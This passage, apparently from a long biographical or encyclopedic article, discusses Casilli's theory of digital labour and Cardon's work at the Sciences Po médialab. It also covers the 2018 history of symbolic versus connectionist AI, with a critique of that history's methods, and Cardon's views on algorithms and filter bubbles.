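In 2019, Casilli published *En attendant les robots*, which the University of Chicago Press published in English as *Waiting for Robots*. Gibert (2020) notes in *Cannibal Machine* that the book's central part continues the debate with Cardon. Casilli now divides digital labor into three kinds: on-demand work, such as driving for Uber; micro-work, such as labelling videos or transcribing scanned documents; and people's unpaid activity on social networks. He estimates that there are a hundred million micro-workers worldwide, including 260,000 in France.

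Much of their work goes into artificial intelligence, because programs that learn from examples often need people to label those examples. In 2015 Casilli wrote that even the most advanced AI was unsuited to compiling playlists or recognising faces in photographs. Programs now do both, but this does not refute him, because people labelled many of the examples they learned from.

The book's main argument against Cardon's position is based on click farms, where people are paid to like and follow on request. One click was worth $0.008 in India in 2019. Casilli reasons that if pressing a button is work for the people paid to do it, it is also work for ordinary users who press the same button. Gibert considers this Casilli's most decisive argument.

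The comparison between an ordinary like and one from a click farm is weaker than it looks. A professional footballer and a child in a park may kick a ball in the same way, but only the footballer is working. More importantly, the two likes are different products. Advertisers value a like as a sign that somebody liked something. A click farm sells an imitation of that sign, and its customers pay for clicks that will pass as unpaid ones. Users' motives, which Casilli wanted to set aside, are therefore part of why an ordinary like is worth money.

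Casilli has better evidence that social media can be unpleasant. He cites field studies in which young people from working-class backgrounds describe the drudgery of checking Facebook to control what others reveal about them. He thus answers Cardon on his own terms, with what users themselves say about their activity. The studies also show that pleasure is a poor general explanation of why people use social media. Gibert replies for the other side that users receive a valuable service for free and may be getting a good deal. That is a question of fairness, and it would arise whether or not users were working.

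The research on click workers therefore shows that Casilli was right that a great deal of badly paid human work goes into services that companies present as automatic. Cardon's point about motives was never an argument against calling that work. Whether unpaid users are also working still depends on how work is defined. The article *Digital labour* helps explain why paid click work and unpaid use are confused, since the term began as a theory of unpaid leisure activity on social media and then spread to many kinds of paid work, often with little connection to the original idea.

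Gibert also wondered what would become of the theory if AI systems learned without labelled data. To a large extent they now do. Developers train language models mainly on unlabelled text, although they still pay people to rate and correct the answers. Labelling is therefore less central than it was in 2019, but what ordinary people have written online is more valuable. In *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Casilli groups paid annotation with users' own content and argues that platforms profit from users' labour whether or not users see it as labour.

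## Professor and director at the Sciences Po médialab, and research on AI

### The laboratory that Latour founded

Cardon moved from Orange to Sciences Po between 2016 and 2018. An Italian festival still introduced him as an Orange researcher in 2016, and he was directing the médialab by the time Kerche and Henriques interviewed him in 2018. He may well have filled one of the two professorships that the médialab advertised in February 2016, though the notice gave no names (*Sciences Po médialab recruits two professors*, bruno-latour.fr, 2016).

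Latour had set up the médialab in 2009 to give social scientists their own instruments, like those of natural scientists. In *Mapping complexity at the Médialab Sciences Po in Paris*, Chardronnet (2016) describes a weekly open meeting in March 2016, with about thirty people around Latour in a basement room. According to *médialab*, its entry in the RNSR, the French register of research units, the laboratory began as a centre of expertise for the digital humanities, and other researchers came to rely on it for technical help and advice on method.

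The tools were at first based mainly on Latour's actor-network theory. Researchers who use it trace how people, objects and ideas become connected, and count anything that changes what others do as an actor. The tools also drew on the work of Gabriel Tarde, a nineteenth-century sociologist who explained society by how beliefs and habits spread as people imitate one another.

Dominique Boullier thought the laboratory's methods did not suit actor-network theory. La Vie des idées (2026) describes him as an emeritus professor at Sciences Po and a former colleague of Latour, and Sciences Po médialab's *Team* lists him among the researchers. *An unexpected journey* (Venturini, Jacomy and colleagues, 2017), which Latour wrote with three others, drew lessons from setting up the laboratory. Boullier replied in 2018 that the laboratory's choice of digital methods was incoherent, according to the summary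 on his publications page at EPFL, a Swiss university (*Dominique Georges Léon Boullier*). The médialab mostly mapped which websites link to which. Such a map shows the position of each site but not the ideas that pass between sites. Since actor-network theory treats ideas as actors, the maps left out something the laboratory's own theory required.

This is a good objection to maps of links, but a weaker one to the laboratory as it later developed, since its team list includes people who study how false information spreads and how opinions change on social networks.

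In the 2018 interview, Cardon said that people discuss best with other disciplines when they have a firm footing in their own. He compared bad interdisciplinary research to bouillabaisse, the Marseille fish soup in which everything boils together for a long time. He no longer wanted to work without computer scientists, because the data had become too large for him to process himself. In his view, sociologists and engineers should work out the questions together, and designers should help make the results understandable to people outside the laboratory.

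Cardon therefore considered the médialab's websites as important as its journal articles. Digital technology shows people their own habits, which they may then change, so a researcher who collects data from a group and shows it the results is running a kind of experiment on it. Cardon did not think everyone had to work this way. He said interviews, surveys and observation were still good methods for studying digital life, although they made this feedback harder to capture.

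The Sciences Po médialab presents four research themes in *The médialab*: digital public space, the environment, culture, and the design and effects of new AI techniques. The last is closest to Cardon's work.

In July 2019, the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a French advisory assembly, introduced Cardon as professor of sociology and director of the médialab in *Questions à Dominique CARDON (médialab Sciencespo)* (2019). Ircam gives him the same posts in an undated note. The médialab's team list has him as "scientific director", alongside a technical director and a secretary-general, but it may be out of date because it still includes Latour, who died in 2022. It is therefore uncertain whether Cardon directs the laboratory in late 2026.

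### A history of AI as a rivalry

Cardon's main publication on AI from these years is a history he wrote with Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières. Cointet, a researcher at the médialab, develops methods for mapping public debate from digital traces. The history draws partly on Mazières's doctoral thesis on machine learning and its algorithms, according to its English version, *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018). The three names are in alphabetical order, so the order does not show who did most.

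*La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) starts from the odd fact that people now use "artificial intelligence" mostly to mean neural networks, which the field's founders had pushed out of it. The founders practised symbolic AI, in which people write explicit symbols and rules and the machine reasons with them. Neural networks belong to connectionist AI, which uses many simple units that learn from data. Deep learning uses many layers of these units.

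A symbolic machine takes data and rules and produces answers, while a connectionist machine that learns from labelled examples takes data and answers and produces the rules, as numbers that few people can interpret. Engineers once made a program recognise a rhinoceros by writing procedures to find edges, corners and other telling features. With a neural network, they supply thousands of photographs of rhinoceroses, from different angles and sometimes showing only part of the body, and the network adjusts itself until it gives the right label.

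Cardon and his co-authors used three sets of publications, which they collected in February 2018 from Web of Science, a database of scientific articles:

- 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence";
- 65,522 on symbolic AI, which they found with terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "tree search";
- 106,278 on connectionist AI, with terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning".

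From the first set, they drew a map of the hundred most cited authors, linking two authors when the same publications regularly cited both. A clustering program divided the map into two. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and David Rumelhart are at the centre of the connectionist cluster. The symbolic cluster includes John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who founded AI. It also includes Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who spent years attacking them. The map links authors who are cited together even if they disagreed, and publications that discuss a dispute usually cite both sides.

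They used the other two sets to build a timeline from 1935 to 2005. It shows connectionist work dominating at first, symbolic work from the 1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work again from the mid-1990s. To explain the changes, they read the technical literature and interviewed three French computer scientists who had helped revive neural networks.

### From feedback to deep learning

The history compares machines by three parts. The "world" is the machine's input, the "calculator" processes it, and the "horizon" is the goal against which the machine measures its results.

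| Period | World | Calculator | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics, 1940s and 1950s | The machine's surroundings | A black box that adjusts itself | Less error, measured by feedback |
| Symbolic AI, 1956 to the early 1970s | A simplified "toy" world | Logical reasoning | The solution of a problem |
| Expert systems, mainly the 1980s | Knowledge from specialists | A choice among hypotheses | Examples and counter-examples |
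| Deep learning, dominant since about 2010 | Masses of data in numerical form | A deep neural network | The smallest error on a chosen objective |

Cybernetics was the study of control through feedback. Norbert Wiener's device for aiming anti-aircraft fire, for example, kept comparing the target's path with its earlier estimates and correcting itself. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a mathematical neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt added learning to this model and built the Perceptron, a machine for recognising images. It had 400 photoelectric cells, and electric motors turned the dials that held the weights.

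McCarthy and Minsky launched the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956 for a different project. McCarthy later admitted that he had wanted to avoid being associated with cybernetics and having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The new field's machines reasoned about chess, geometry or a few blocks on a table, where a programmer could describe everything in advance. Between 1964 and 1974, a small circle at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received 75 per cent of the AI research money from two American military funders, ARPA and the Air Force.

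Minsky and Seymour Papert attacked the rival approach in a book of 1969. They showed that a Perceptron with a single layer cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. For one unit the proof is short. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t:

- With both inputs off the unit must stay silent, so t ≥ 0.
- With only one input on it must fire, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t.
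- Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

A second layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect "at least one" and another can detect "both" and cancel the first unit's output. But Minsky and Papert had targeted the simplified machine, and Cardon and his co-authors call their book an excommunication. Rosenblatt died in 1971, funding stopped, and the few people who continued worked outside AI.

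Symbolic AI then ran into trouble too, because its programs did poorly outside their toy worlds, and funders lost patience in the early 1970s. It recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if fever, then look for infection". MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had 600 rules. A separate program decided when to apply each one. Companies bought such systems to configure computers or find faults in locomotives, but the lists of rules became enormously complex and still missed much of what people know. The three authors remark that everyone in the field admired Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense, but nobody used it.

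Connectionists meanwhile found a practical way to train several layers. In backpropagation, a program measures the error at the output and works backwards through the network, correcting each weight according to its share in the error. LeCun used it in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. But from about 1995 to 2007, conferences kept rejecting papers on neural networks. One researcher interviewed for the study recalls that when LeCun visited the laboratory, nobody wanted to have lunch with him.

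Critics objected at the time that neural networks were "not convex". Training lowers a measure of error step by step. When that measure is convex, it is shaped like a single bowl, and a method that reaches the bottom has found the best solution. A neural network's error has many hollows, and training may stop in a poor one. Support vector machines, then the favoured method, were guaranteed to avoid this. When the main machine-learning conference rejected their papers in 2007, the connectionists held their own session at a hotel in Vancouver and brought participants there by bus. LeCun argued that if a method works without a guarantee, the theory needs changing.

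Large collections of data settled the dispute. LeCun had trained his network on 9,298 handwritten digits, whereas ImageNet, a database of photographs, grew to 14 million images. Thousands of people on Mechanical Turk labelled them, the sort of paid click work that interested Casilli. Graphics processors made training up to 70 times faster. At a competition in 2012, Hinton's team astonished specialists in computer vision. The researcher who tells the story remembers error rates of about 27 per cent for the best rivals and 17 per cent for Hinton's team. The team published figures of 26.2 and 15.3 per cent, a similar gap.

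Cardon and his co-authors argue that machines that learn from data still depend on theory. Someone has to break the data into pixels or letters, choose the objective and, for many tasks, label the answers. Engineers also decide how many layers a network has and how to connect them, often by trial and error. The theory that was once written into rules is now in the design of the network. Critics who look for bias in the programmers' intentions may therefore miss it, and the three authors advise them to examine the data, the architecture and the objective as well.

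### How well the history holds up

The article's timeline and interviews are harder to reconcile than its clear story suggests. The timeline puts connectionism clearly ahead from the mid-1990s, just when the people interviewed remember rejection and ridicule, because it counts older works that later publications cite. A 1997 paper that was neglected at the time scores highly if thousands of people cite it after 2012. The timeline is therefore a good measure of which work proved influential, but a poor measure of who held power at the time. The early lead of cybernetics may have the same cause, since deep learning researchers still cite McCulloch and Pitts as their starting point.

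The choice of search terms also affects the results. "Minimax" matches symbolic game-playing programs, but also statistical work unrelated to AI. Neither list includes support vector machines, although they were the main competitors to neural networks for more than a decade. Because the map has only two sides, Vladimir Vapnik, who helped invent those machines, appears among the connectionists. The three interviews are also all with people on the winning side, so they are better evidence of how exclusion felt than of whether the reviewers had good reasons. One interviewee concedes that for years hardly anyone could get the networks to work.

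Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, objected to deep learning itself. According to the article, he argued that it handles cases between known examples but not really new ones, needs enormous amounts of labelled data, reasons badly with abstractions and is hard to explain. Cardon and his co-authors report these criticisms fairly, but they also picture the symbolists gripping the edge of a cliff with one hand as they call for a mixture of both approaches. Since 2018, the points about labels and abstract reasoning have lost most of their force, because language models need far fewer labels and neural networks now write working software and prove new theorems, but the networks are still hard to explain.

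Mixing the two approaches has worked better than the joke about the cliff suggests. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with tree search, which is on the article's list of symbolic terms. Language models now often hand calculations to ordinary programs or use a proof checker to test their reasoning. These systems combine a network that learned from examples with software that follows explicit rules, so a strict contrast between the two applies only to their parts.

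Language models fit the central point of the 2018 account well. Cardon and his two co-authors wrote that connectionists empty the calculator so that the world can supply its own horizon. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and because the text already contains that word, no one has to add labels. But developers then train the model further on people's ratings and on written instructions about how it should behave. Part of the horizon therefore comes from the company again, in plain language, and critics have good reason to ask about the company's intentions.

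Boullier (2024), in *IA générative*, instead treats generative AI as a radical new branch, distinct from the symbolic and connectionist AI that social scientists had studied for years. This is hard to defend technically, because language models are neural networks that developers train by backpropagation. It makes more sense as a classification by use, since a program that writes essays for millions of people raises questions that a program for reading postcodes does not.

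### Robots in the press and algorithms in use

At the end of the 2018 article, Cardon and his co-authors complain that popular images of AI come from science fiction inspired by the symbolic period. They point out that Minsky advised the makers of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They consider these images outdated and less interesting than the real machines.

Cardon returned to public images of AI in a 2022 study of press coverage, written with Maxime Crépel, a research engineer at the médialab. They distinguish prophecies about autonomous robots from criticism of algorithms already in use. In January 2026, Dubois (2026), a professor of social science at Liège, cited their work when he told a committee of the Belgian parliament that the controversy over AI divides into promises and threats.

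The distinction is useful because the two kinds of claim need different evidence. People who say a recommendation system harms its users can look for the harm, whereas a prediction about future robots depends on an argument about where the technology is going. But the distinction does not show that the prophecies are wrong, and a prophecy can become a criticism as technology changes. Companies now sell software agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a warning about autonomy that was a prophecy when Crépel and Cardon published can now be a criticism of an existing product.

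Cardon's textbook *Culture numérique* (2019) grew out of his teaching at Sciences Po and covers topics from the origins of the internet to platforms and AI. Its premise is that people make digital technology and it changes them in turn, so everyone needs to know something about how it works.

### His public positions

Cardon takes a middle position on algorithms because he thinks critics must understand them before attacking them. In 2018 he told Kerche and Henriques that he did not see algorithms as a single system of manipulation serving economic interests. He agreed that they could standardise and steer people, and called Facebook toxic. But he said that an algorithm is only a procedure, and that engineers can design it to encourage curiosity and variety as easily as to be narrow and alienating. He was then studying how far users could adjust the settings. This approach is practical, but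 it does not explain why a company would offer settings that reduce its income.

He also doubted that algorithms shut most people in "filter bubbles", where they see only opinions they share. He argued that researchers who look at one platform forget that its users also watch television, listen to the radio and visit other sites. Readers chose newspapers that suited their politics long before Facebook. In the countries whose research he knew, including France and the United States, people saw more from the opposing side on Facebook and Twitter than in their ordinary lives.

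Cardon made exceptions for small extreme groups and was unsure about WhatsApp in Brazil. He also thought that the web widened the gap between people who follow the news and people who ignore it. His argument counters the claim that most people live in a bubble, but a minority may live in one even if the average person doesn't. It also barely covers influence without isolation, as when a feed shows both sides but puts the angriest posts first. He was describing feeds that users partly built by choosing friends, whereas on the video services that have since become popular, the program chooses much more of what people see.

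His preference for the term "machine learning" in the same interview follows from the history he published that year. Most of the recent progress had come from learning methods, while the term "artificial intelligence" recalled the older promise of a machine that reasons. He also applied the point to globalisation, expecting the same program, even one written by an American company, to behave somewhat differently in Brazil and in France because it would learn from different users.

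These 2018 statements are about ranking and recommendation, not existential risk or laws for generative AI. He later joined the debate that followed ChatGPT as one of twelve contributors to *L'IA peut-elle nous remplacer ?* (Can AI replace us?), a 64-page book for general readers (Cardon, García and colleagues, 2024). The other contributors include the mathematician Cédric Villani, the philosopher Daniel Andler and the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier. The médialab has since started a project on language models called EL2MP, but the public entry for its website, code.gouv.fr's *medialab / EL2MP*, lists no researchers, so it is unclear whether Cardon is involved.
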